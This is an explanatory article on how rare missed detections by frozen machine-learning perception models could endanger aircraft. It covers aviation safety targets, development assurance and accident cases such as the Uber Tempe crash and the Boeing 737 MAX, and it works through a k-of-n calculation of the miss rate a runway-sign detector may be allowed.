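# Rare errors of learned models in aviation: how one missed detection can endanger a flight, and how such errors can be bounded

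## What are missed detections, model bias and aviation safety targets?

Aircraft makers are beginning to use machine learning for tasks that once needed a pilot's eyes, such as finding a runway in a camera image, reading a taxiway sign or spotting another aircraft. This software can be right in nearly every image and still fail to report the one object that matters, an error called a missed detection. Engineers cannot find the error by reading the code, because no programmer wrote the rule that went wrong, and ordinary testing may never reveal it if it is rare enough. Aviation has long had numerical limits on how often a dangerous failure may happen. Even when nobody is attacking the software, it is difficult to show that its rare errors stay below those limits.

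### From an image to a yes or no

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from statistical relationships it learns from a large collection of example data. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* contrasts this with ordinary software, where programmers write the logic directly and then check that the code does what they intended.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines a learned model in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning as a parameterised function, a formula with adjustable numbers that turns an input into an output. In supervised learning, the usual method for detectors, developers supply images labelled with the right answers. A cost function measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. Developers measure performance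 on a separate test set of images not used in training. They then freeze the model, so that it does not go on learning in service. EASA's paper covers only frozen models, and all the learned models discussed here are frozen.

An image reaches the detector as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The model puts these through its formula and produces a score, say between 0 and 1, which should be high when the image contains a sign and low when it does not. The score is not yet an answer. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the software reports a sign whenever the score reaches it. (A score of 0.9 need not mean a 90% chance that a sign is there. That holds only if the developers have checked the scores against real frequencies.)

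Either the sign is there or it isn't, and either the detector reports it or it doesn't, which makes four outcomes. A report of a real sign is a correct detection, or true positive. Silence about a real sign is a missed detection, or false negative. A report of a sign that does not exist is a false alarm, or false positive, and silence where there is nothing to report is a true negative. Recall is the share of real cases that the model detects:

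recall = correct detections ÷ (correct detections + missed detections)

The miss rate is one minus recall. False alarms do not affect either measure, so a detector that reported a sign in every image would have perfect recall but be useless.

Suppose developers try a detector on 1,000 images, of which 200 show a sign. The numbers here are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Signs detected | Signs missed | False alarms | True negatives | Recall | All answers correct |
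|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 170 | 30 | 1 | 799 | 85% | 96.9% |
| 0.5 | 190 | 10 | 8 | 792 | 95% | 98.2% |
| 0.2 | 198 | 2 | 60 | 740 | 99% | 93.8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 eliminates eight of the ten misses but adds 52 false alarms, so the overall share of correct answers falls. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. False alarms can be harmful too, because a crew that hears too many of them may stop paying attention. If the model gives a real sign a score close to zero, the detector will miss it at any usable threshold, and only a better model or a second source of information will help.

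The table's figures are for single images, but an aircraft taxiing towards a sign captures many images of it in one encounter. A detector that misses the sign in ten images and finds it in the eleventh has still detected it, provided the eleventh comes early enough. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it was calculated per image or per encounter.

### Three meanings of bias

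Data bias means that the training or test data do not represent the conditions of use. For instance, a team might collect all its sign images at dry, sunny airports. If the test images come from the same airports, measured recall will look excellent even if the model misses signs in snow.

Model bias is a systematic tendency of the model to err in the same direction or under the same conditions. For example, a runway detector may always place the runway edge slightly too far left, or a sign detector may regularly fail against a low sun. EASA's glossary uses the term more narrowly, for errors that come from wrong assumptions in the learning process and leave the model too crude to capture the relevant relationships (underfitting). The opposite fault is variance, where the model is too sensitive to small quirks of its training set (overfitting). Here, model bias covers systematic errors from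 any cause. Data bias often produces them, but a model that is too simple can also err systematically on good data. In both cases, the errors tend to cluster in particular conditions.

The third meaning of bias is unfair treatment of people, the sense most readers will know from the news. EASA covers it in its ethics chapter, under diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The agency specifies that this heading concerns individuals and groups of people, and it leaves bias in data sets to its technical guidance on "learning assurance", the evidence that a training process has worked. It also notes that the fairness heading may not apply to every aviation use. For example, it would not apply to a model that looks for debris on a runway, but it could apply to one that assesses trainee pilots, another use on EASA's list. The two topics overlap, since the ethics chapter also asks developers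 to avoid unfair bias in data and models where it could harm safety. However, the rare errors discussed here are a matter of data bias and model bias rather than fairness.

Data is unrepresentative when it does not reflect the model's operating domain, which is the stated set of conditions, such as weather, light, airports and speeds, in which the model is meant to work. EASA calls this the operational design domain and reserves "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system around the model. The description of the domain consists of parameters, each with a range and a distribution. It should also record how the parameters depend on one another, because the acceptable range of one may vary with the value of another.

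EASA has names for the unusual cases in and around this domain. An edge case is rare on one parameter, such as an unusually low sun. A corner case is rare on at least two at once. An outlier falls outside the stated range of some parameter, so a check on that parameter can in principle catch it. A novelty is harder to catch because it lies inside the domain as written, but would lie outside if the domain included one more parameter. For example, if the domain specifies visibility and sun angle but not wet pavement, glare from a wet taxiway could be a novelty, and every check against the written domain would pass it.

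EASA asks for data that are both representative, meaning distributed like real operations, and complete, meaning they cover the whole domain well enough. These two demands can conflict. If one landing in 10,000 combines fresh snow with a low sun, a representative sample of 10,000 landings will contain about one example, which is hardly enough to train a model on and far too little to measure its miss rate.

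The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a learned controller that beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it once the track changed slightly. Its training had not prepared it for the new conditions. Detection models have the same weakness, although the parallel is loose because this model steered and did not detect anything.

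### Failure conditions and their targets

Aviation safety analysis starts from a failure's effect on the flight, which determines how much a missed detection matters. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration for large aeroplanes, gives the example of a windshear predictor, a device that warns of sudden changes of wind ahead. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict windshear. An analyst can treat a learned detector the same way, listing the wrong outputs it might send to the crew or the autopilot, even though its inner workings may be obscure.

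The analyst then asks what failure condition could follow. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it that one or more failures cause, taking account of the phase of flight and of adverse conditions such as weather. (The FAA also counts effects on other people, such as ground crew.) Severity decides how often it may happen:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Usual target per flight hour | Usual DAL |
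|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work; possibly injuries | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be reliable, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ | A |

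The last column gives the development assurance level, which the next part discusses further. A failure with no effect on safety has no target and falls under level E.

The targets are averages over a fleet. The FAA defines them as the number of times a failure condition is expected to occur during the whole operating life of an aircraft type, divided by the total hours that all aircraft of that type will fly. Take a type with 1,000 aircraft, each of which flies 60,000 hours before retirement, for a total of 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁷ per hour, a given hazardous condition would occur about six times over the life of the type. At 10⁻⁹, a given catastrophic condition would occur 0.06 times on average, so it would most likely never happen. These figures roughly match the FAA's verbal terms, since it expects an "extremely remote" condition to occur a few times in the life of a type and an "extremely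 improbable" one not to occur at all.

The FAA allows some leeway in applying these figures. It may accept a result within a factor of two of the target for a remote condition, and within a factor of three for the two rarer grades. Minor conditions need no calculation. The agency first attached numbers to its terms in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement. It still treats meeting them as some evidence that a design is safe, but not necessarily enough.

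Whatever the average failure rate, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent count as a single failure. This rule makes it harder to justify relying on a second detector for safety. Two models that share a camera or learned from the same images may well miss the same sign for the same reason, which is a common-cause failure.

### Why software has a level and no failure rate

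A development assurance level (DAL) sets how rigorously developers must specify, check and document an item, based on the harm its failure could cause. The levels run from A, the strictest, to E. In its 2024 paper, EASA excluded learned models from levels A and B for the time being.

A DAL is not a probability, and certifying software at level A does not certify that it fails only once in a billion hours. A manufacturer can estimate how often a valve fails by observing thousands of them as they wear out. Software faults are instead design errors, present in every copy from the start, and the same inputs in the same state will normally cause the same failure every time. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, so it relies on activities meant to find and remove them during development.

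The FAA still regards testing every possibility as an option for finding errors in simple systems. For complex systems, this may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system might be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Developers then rely on development assurance, in which they write down the requirements, trace each function back to them, and gather evidence that they have found and corrected the errors. When analysts later calculate the probability of a failure condition, they usually count only the reliability of the hardware and the incoming data, not that of the software.

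Learned models fit this scheme badly. Development assurance needs requirements that can be traced into the code, and nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels make a runway sign. However, developers routinely measure a learned model's error rate on a test set. Where a safety assessment needs a figure, EASA wants those measurements to provide a conservative estimate of how often each kind of failure will occur. It acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis is hard and needs more work.

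A frozen model normally gives the same score every time it processes the same image, so the chance of a missed detection comes from variation in the scenes the camera sees. A recall of 99% therefore describes how the model performed on a particular collection of images, and it may not hold at an airport that looks different. A valve's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers have had decades to learn which surroundings matter.

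### Where aviation uses learned models in 2026

Most current work on AI in aviation is outside the most critical functions. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described AI as moving from research into practical aviation applications and expected near-term uses to be incremental. Military Aerospace likewise reports that AI already supports many airline operations but has not yet advanced into safety-critical roles.

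Advisory uses are the largest group. EASA lists assistance to aircrew and air traffic controllers, support for flight operations and analysis of safety data. An earlier EASA example is a model that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot can accept or amend. A wrong suggestion can still do harm, but a person has a chance to correct it before it affects the aircraft.

Missed detections matter most directly in perception. The cases that EASA worked through in 2024 include camera-based landing guidance, developed with the company Daedalean, and an automatic taxiing system with Boeing. EASA used these cases to try out its guidance, so they show what industry has proposed rather than what airlines use. Undated EASA slides also include detecting debris on runways and objects on a drone's delivery pad. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released for comment a new version of its concept paper that extends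 to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent.

For maintenance, EASA mentions models that predict when parts will need attention. Its 2024 cases also include finding damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and heat images. This is a detection task like the others, but the aircraft is on the ground and an inspector has time to look again.

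## How can one missed detection lead to an accident?

A missed detection leads to an accident only if the hazard is real, every other source of warning also fails, and the time to avoid the hazard runs out. If a detector misses a lorry on the runway, the controller or the pilots may still see it early enough for the aircraft to climb away safely.

These steps are not independent. Fog that hides the lorry from the camera also hides it from the pilots, so they are least able to catch the model's errors when it is most likely to make them. A crew that has learned to rely on the detector may look out of the window less.

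How close a missed detection comes to causing an accident depends largely on whether the model is the only source of warning, how long the hazard stays detectable, whether anyone can tell that the model has failed, and how much authority the model's output has. Authority here means what the aircraft does in response to the output before a person agrees. A signal connected to the brakes has far more authority than a message on a display.

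### Seconds in the air, weeks in the hangar

For example, an airliner approaching at 140 knots covers 72 metres every second. If its camera can make out a lorry on the runway from 1.5 kilometres, about 21 seconds remain, and the crew needs several of them to react and start climbing. At ten images a second, the detector has about 200 chances to find the lorry. However, the images all show the same lorry in the same light, so a frozen model that gives one image a low score will probably give the next one a low score too. The score for a white lorry on a snowy runway could stay below the detection threshold until it is too late to avoid a collision.

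Another aircraft on a collision course is hard to detect in time. Two light aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each, 3.7 kilometres apart, will meet in 30 seconds. At that distance, a ten-metre wingspan covers about ten pixels of a camera image that spreads 60 degrees over 4,000 pixels. Apparent size doubles each time the distance halves, so the wingspan covers 20 pixels with 15 seconds left and 40 with 7.5 seconds left, when there is little time to turn. On a steady collision course, the other aircraft also stays at the same point in view, so there is little movement to catch the pilot's eye. Air traffic control or a transponder-based warning may still help, but if the other aircraft has no transponder and no controller is watching, the pilot may have only the model and their own eyes to rely on.

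A maintenance model might fail to flag a worn engine bearing six weeks before it breaks. An inspector may still find the wear, or a mechanic may notice metal particles in the oil. Even if the bearing breaks in flight, the aircraft may have a second engine. This miss is far less urgent than the other two misses, but easier to overlook because nothing happens for weeks. If the airline inspects less often because it expects the model to catch wear, the model may become the only source of warning.

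### A pedestrian in view for 5.6 seconds

A well-documented failure of perception software happened on a street in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental self-driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the street. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates road crashes as well as air accidents. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's recordings.

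The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", a task that developers usually give to learned models. It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of its class. But whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It also gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

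| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
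| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the end, so this was not strictly a missed detection. A test that checked only whether the software had reported an object would have counted the encounter as a success. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would walk across the car's lane. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When the classification briefly held steady, it was wrong, and the software predicted that she would travel along the road like a vehicle.

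Discarding the earlier positions was a design decision about how to use the classifier's output, and Uber reversed it after the crash. An aircraft that tracks other traffic from image to image could have the same weakness if its tracker discards an object's earlier positions whenever the detector changes the object's label.

The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second. Its system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, or 2.1 seconds of travel at its initial speed. The software did not place the woman fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

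The system then held off braking for one second. Uber had programmed this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the pause began. When the pause ended, full braking could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking only to reduce the force of an impact, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, and it hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

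The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber had switched them off while its system was driving. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop watching automation.

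### When a false alarm is worse

Uber had a real problem to solve, because braking hard for things that are not there is also dangerous. On a runway, it can be more dangerous than missing something. Before each take-off, an airliner's crew calculates a decision speed, V1. Up to that speed, the aircraft can still stop on the remaining runway. Beyond it, the crew should normally continue the take-off even if something has gone wrong.

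An aircraft at 140 knots has four times the kinetic energy it had at 70 knots, and the brakes must absorb much of it to stop the aircraft. A false alarm at walking pace delays the flight by a few minutes, but one just below V1 can lead to burst tyres, a brake fire or an overrun. If an automatic system brakes for a false alarm after V1, the aircraft may have too little runway left either to stop or to regain flying speed. Airliners already suppress many less urgent warnings during the fast part of the take-off run to avoid needless stops.

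Because real obstacles are rare, even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a vehicle blocks the runway in one take-off in a million. A detector that never misses a vehicle but raises a false alarm at high speed in one take-off in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every true one. Stopping at every alarm is worthwhile if a collision does more than ten times as much harm as the average needless stop, which seems likely.

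With one false alarm in every 1,000 take-offs, however, the detector would cause 1,000 needless stops for each real obstacle. If one in 500 of those stops ended in a serious overrun, it would cause two serious accidents for each collision it prevented. A false alarm on approach is usually less dangerous, because pilots normally respond by climbing away and trying again. The same detector might therefore need a lower alarm threshold for landing than for take-off.

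A false alarm from a maintenance model usually just wastes money and time, but it can also lead a mechanic to replace a good part with a bad one. The sensor that set off the first Boeing 737 MAX accident was a replacement installed the day before, although in that case mechanics had good reason to change the old one.

### One bad sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

In both 737 MAX accidents, software with a great deal of control over the aircraft acted on one false reading. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The software was ordinary code that followed a fixed rule, and neither accident involved a learned model.

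The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), it became active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the wing stalls if this angle grows too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. Each accident began with the equivalent of a detector's false alarm, because MCAS responded to a high angle that did not exist.

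The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that a repair shop had most likely miscalibrated it. On the Ethiopian aircraft, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after lift-off. The NTSB attributes this to an impact with a foreign object, probably a bird, that broke off the sensor's vane. It objects that Ethiopia's final report omitted the evidence for this.

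The pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on their control wheels, but it acted again five seconds later if the high reading persisted. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS commanded the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. By the end, the pilots needed more than 100 pounds of force on the control column to hold the nose up, while the regulatory limit was 75. The recorded data suggest that the Ethiopian crew cut power to the electric trim, as the procedure for a runaway stabiliser requires, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. Power to the trim seems to have returned shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

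Aviation rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, so a design that depended on one sensor should not have passed. It passed because Boeing had graded an unintended MCAS activation as only "major", assuming that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. According to the KNKT, that grade did not require a second sensor input or the detailed analysis that could have exposed the dependence on one sensor. The investigators also noted that safety assessments often rely on the crew to contain a failure but leave human error out of the probability calculation. A developer could make the same mistake with a learned detector by grading its misses as minor on the assumption that the pilot will notice them.

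Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the NTSB found that the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the faulty sensor, which in real flight also set off other warnings. The Lion Air captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crew spent their time on the checklist for unreliable airspeed but could not finish it.

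### Silent and announced failures

An announced failure is one that the equipment reports, so that the crew can stop relying on it. The Lion Air crew received many warnings, but none identified the faulty sensor. The 737 MAX was supposed to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack readings differed. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed the error during certification. When Boeing found out, it decided that the missing message was not a safety-of-flight issue and left the correction for the next display software update.

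The previous evening, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. They too faced repeated nose-down commands, but the captain cut off the electric trim and they continued to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. Their logbook entry mentioned neither the shaking column nor the uncommanded trim. Mechanics had time to find the fault before the next flight, but they followed instructions for disagreeing speed and altitude readings, which did not require them to test the angle-of-attack value. The KNKT believes that an "AOA DISAGREE" message would most likely have gone into the logbook and led the mechanics to the sensor.

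When a learned detector misses a lorry on the runway, it produces the same output as it does for an empty runway, so the output gives no sign of the error. A disagreement between two sensors is easier to catch, because the aircraft can subtract one reading from the other and report the difference.

Having the model report when it is unsure could partly address this problem. Participants at an industry forum suggested that in some uses an explicit warning of low confidence may be safer than a misleading answer (Flight Safety Foundation, *Data and AI for Operational Safety*, 2026). Such a warning could help when the score is just below the threshold, but not when it is near zero.

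### How the industry responds to a single event

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air pitched nose-down without a command from the crew. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that this lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to the preliminary NTSB text reprinted in *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026).

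Four weeks later, on 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data essential to the flight controls. European and US authorities issued emergency orders the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected flight-control computers before the next flight, though they could make a few flights without passengers to reach a workshop. Airbus (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change by 1 December. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need work, which would take three hours each.

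The authorities acted before the cause was proven. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described the computer's malfunction as only a possible contributing factor. It justified the order by the worst that the same fault might do on another flight, which was to move the elevator uncommanded and so possibly overload the aircraft's structure. That risk mattered more than the small loss of height that had occurred.

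This case did not involve a learned model either, but the same reasoning would apply to one. Every copy of a frozen model is identical, so one confirmed miss in service could cast doubt on every aircraft that uses it. Airbus had another version of the computer that airlines could install within hours, but a remedy for a learned model might take much longer. An older version of a detector might miss the same object, and retraining would change the model's scores on other images too, so its developers would need to test it again.

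Regulators and manufacturers have not always acted as decisively on one event as they did with the A320, which had the advantage of a quick fix. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing gave operators information about MCAS and began work on a software update, but the 737 MAX kept flying, and a second crash came less than five months later.

### What the accident record can show so far

Accident statistics cannot yet show how often learned models endanger flights, because so few are used where a missed detection could do so. Participants at a Flight Safety Foundation forum in mid-2026 heard that AI already supports safety reporting, training, the analysis of past occurrences and decision-making, where people normally have time to catch a wrong output. The forum was about safety management and did not include a count of the models on board aircraft.

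With so few aircraft, even a record with no hazardous events would be weak evidence of safety. If 100 aircraft carried a learned detector and each flew 1,000 hours, they would fly 100,000 hours in total. If the detector's misses caused a hazardous condition once in a million flight hours, ten times the usual limit, the expected number of events would be 0.1. Most likely none would occur, and the detector would look safe.

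Investigators also need recordings of the sensor data and the software's outputs. If a drone hits a wire, its software may have failed to detect the wire, or may have detected it and steered badly, and the wreckage alone may not show which. Uber's car had stored both kinds of data, so the NTSB could time each change in the software's classification to a tenth of a second.

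## What error rate does a flight-safety target allow a model?

Flight records are still too sparse to show how often learned detectors endanger aircraft, so engineers start with the safety target and calculate how often the model may be wrong. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Ganesh Pai, 2025) does this for a system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while they taxi. In theory, the detector can miss the sign in as many as one image out of ten and still meet its target.

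### Six hits out of twelve

Pai adapted the example, an emergency braking system, from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft sends video to a neural network as a series of images. For each image, the network reports either a No Entry sign (a hit) or nothing (a miss, if a sign is there). Ordinary code then counts the hits in 12 successive images. If there are at least six, in any order, the code confirms the sign and a controller triggers a cockpit warning. Engineers call this a k-of-n rule, here with k = 6 and n = 12.

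The number 12 comes from the time available. The system has to work at taxiing speeds of up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the detection range is 85 metres. At that speed, the aircraft covers 46 metres in the three seconds the pilot gets to react, and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm the sign, so the camera must supply about ten images a second. At 15 knots, more than seven seconds remain, enough for many more images.

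*Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study of object detection in cars, chooses its window in a similar way. It multiplies a reaction time of half a second by 30 images a second to get 15 images, and treats an error as persistent if it appears in at least ten of them.

Requiring several hits keeps a single false hit from setting off the warning. Tolerating several misses is just as useful, because detectors often lose an object for a moment. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video, calls this "detector flicker". Motion blur, a change of light or a partial obstruction can push an object's score below the threshold in one image, although the object is still visible. To compensate, the system keeps a confirmed object on its list for up to two images without a detection. The 6-of-12 rule allows far more misses, up to six in twelve images.

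### From the aircraft's target to the detector's

Pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs themselves, and the system is there in case they are distracted. For this reason, Dmitriev and colleagues graded a missing or wrong alert as minor, which gives it a target of 10⁻³ per flight hour. (The FAA's system-safety rule for large aeroplanes applies to taxiing as well as to flight.)

That grade is open to question. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) assigns a similar detector level D if it only informs the pilots, level C if it warns of hazards or brakes automatically, and level B or A if it supports fully autonomous taxiing. Level C usually corresponds to major failures, whose target is 100 times stricter than the target for minor ones. Pai's system warns of a hazard and can also brake, although Pai leaves the braking out of the calculation.

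A fault tree divides the target among the parts of the system. The analyst puts the unwanted event, here a missing alert, at the top and its possible causes underneath: a malfunction of the cockpit warning system, some other hardware failure, or a detector that fails to confirm the sign. Any one of these is enough to lose the alert. If their probabilities are small, the probability of a missing alert is roughly their sum, which has to stay below the target.

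Pai corrected the 2024 study's tree, which had treated a missing alert as if the alert system had stopped working. But a detector can miss a sign while every part of the system is running normally. Pai kept the earlier budgets, though, which allot missed signs 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. That is a tenth of the full target, which comes to 4 × 10⁻³ over the four-hour average flight that both studies assume.

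They also assume that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, which halves the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai gives this as a limit per taxi operation, which makes sense if each flight has one sign on the way out and one on the way in. The detector may then miss one sign in 5,000. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) gives a general version of this step, in which the acceptable error probability depends on an hourly limit for dangerous failures and on how often the system has to act. If each flight passed ten signs instead of two, the limit would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, and a detector that only just met Pai's figure would miss signs five times as often as allowed.

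### Why 90% recall can be enough on paper

Pai treats each image like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "miss" with probability p, and assumes that the tosses are independent. The number of misses in 12 images then follows the binomial distribution. Since the rule needs six hits, it can absorb six misses, and a seventh loses the sign:

P(sign lost) = Σ C(12, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7, 8, …, 12

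C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the 12 images are misses. There are 792 ways to choose seven. With p = 0.1, each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the chance of exactly seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Eight or more misses add only about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of losing the sign is therefore 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. It reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, or a recall of 90%, which leaves some margin.

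Pai's 90% recall applies to single images, but the crew depends on the result for the whole encounter. If the misses are independent, the 6-of-12 rule confirms 99.995% of signs, because a sign goes unconfirmed only if the model misses it in at least seven of the 12 images. The single-image figure sounds poor for aviation on its own. In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, the engineer George Pappas remarks that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97%, and that there is a critical gap between such performance and what a safety-critical system needs.

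The choice of k matters a great deal. The same formula gives these results for other rules:

| Hits required out of 12 | Misses that lose the sign | Chance of losing it at a 10% miss rate | Highest miss rate within the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.3% |
| 6 | 7 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.4% |
| 5 | 8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 17.2% |
| 1 | 12 | 10⁻¹² | 49% |

If one hit were enough, a detector that missed the sign in almost half of all images would pass, but the crew would get a warning for every false hit. Pai's calculation leaves out false alarms and assumes that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that omitting false alarms and wrong classifications makes the requirements too optimistic.

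The permitted miss rate per image also changes surprisingly little with the target. If a missing alert counted as major and everything else stayed the same, the limit would fall to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign, but the permitted miss rate would fall only from 12% to about 6%. If it counted as hazardous, the limit would be 2 × 10⁻⁸ and the permitted miss rate about 3%. A target 10,000 times stricter would therefore cut the permitted miss rate only by a factor of about four, because losing a sign takes seven misses and the formula multiplies their probabilities together. That multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent.

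### Can a deterministic model have a failure probability?

Some engineers would reject the calculation before considering independence, because a frozen model is deterministic. Pai also assigns the learned component a probability of error, whereas the usual practice is to leave software errors out of the calculation.

Pai's justification is that the images vary even though the model does not. Imagine a list of every image the camera could deliver, with the frequency at which each occurs in service. The model gets some of these images wrong, and always the same ones. Its failure probability is the sum of their frequencies:

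P(failure) = Σ Pr(x), summed over every input x that the model gets wrong

For example, a detector might always miss a wet sign against a low sun and never miss any other. If one sign in 2,000 looks like that, the detector will miss one sign in 2,000 in the long run, even though its response to any particular sign isn't random. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the same formula for traditional software. It adds that the assessor is uncertain because nobody knows which inputs the program will meet or exactly which ones make it fail.

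This argument is much older than machine learning. A pioneer interviewed in *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls that many experts considered software failure deterministic because it comes from a human mistake in the code, and that contractors insisted their software did not fail. The pioneer answered that most programs have so many possible inputs that failures can be treated as random. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) likewise models software as a fixed mapping with random inputs and counts the failures. In the nuclear industry, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues developed a way to estimate software failure probabilities from the quality of the development process and the number of defects likely to remain.

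Perhaps the best argument for using failure frequencies is that some faults matter far more than others, and a test of correctness alone treats them all alike. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent ten times as many.

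The opposing view, which underlies development assurance, is that software, learned or not, is either correct or incorrect. Its strongest argument is that a failure probability depends on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. Zhao himself stresses that two users of the same program can face different failure probabilities, because one of them meets the troublesome inputs more often. If the signs at an airline's home airport face the evening sun, its detector might miss ten times as many signs as an identical detector at another airline. A regulator who approves an average error rate is therefore also approving a forecast of where, when and in what weather the aircraft will taxi.

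The average is also a poor guide to a particular crew's risk. A detector that misses a certain sign at sunset will probably miss it at sunset tomorrow. Crews who taxi past that sign at sunset therefore face a risk of a miss close to one, while the risk for most others is close to zero. Engineers ought to fix such a defect once they know about it, but its low probability could become an excuse for leaving it in place.

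Pai is right that the frequency exists, provided the mix of inputs is stable. Nobody expects a learned detector to be right about every possible image, so the "correct or incorrect" view would class all of them as incorrect and make a good detector no more acceptable than a bad one. But the objections do show that a failure probability means little without a description of the operating domain that includes how often each condition occurs.

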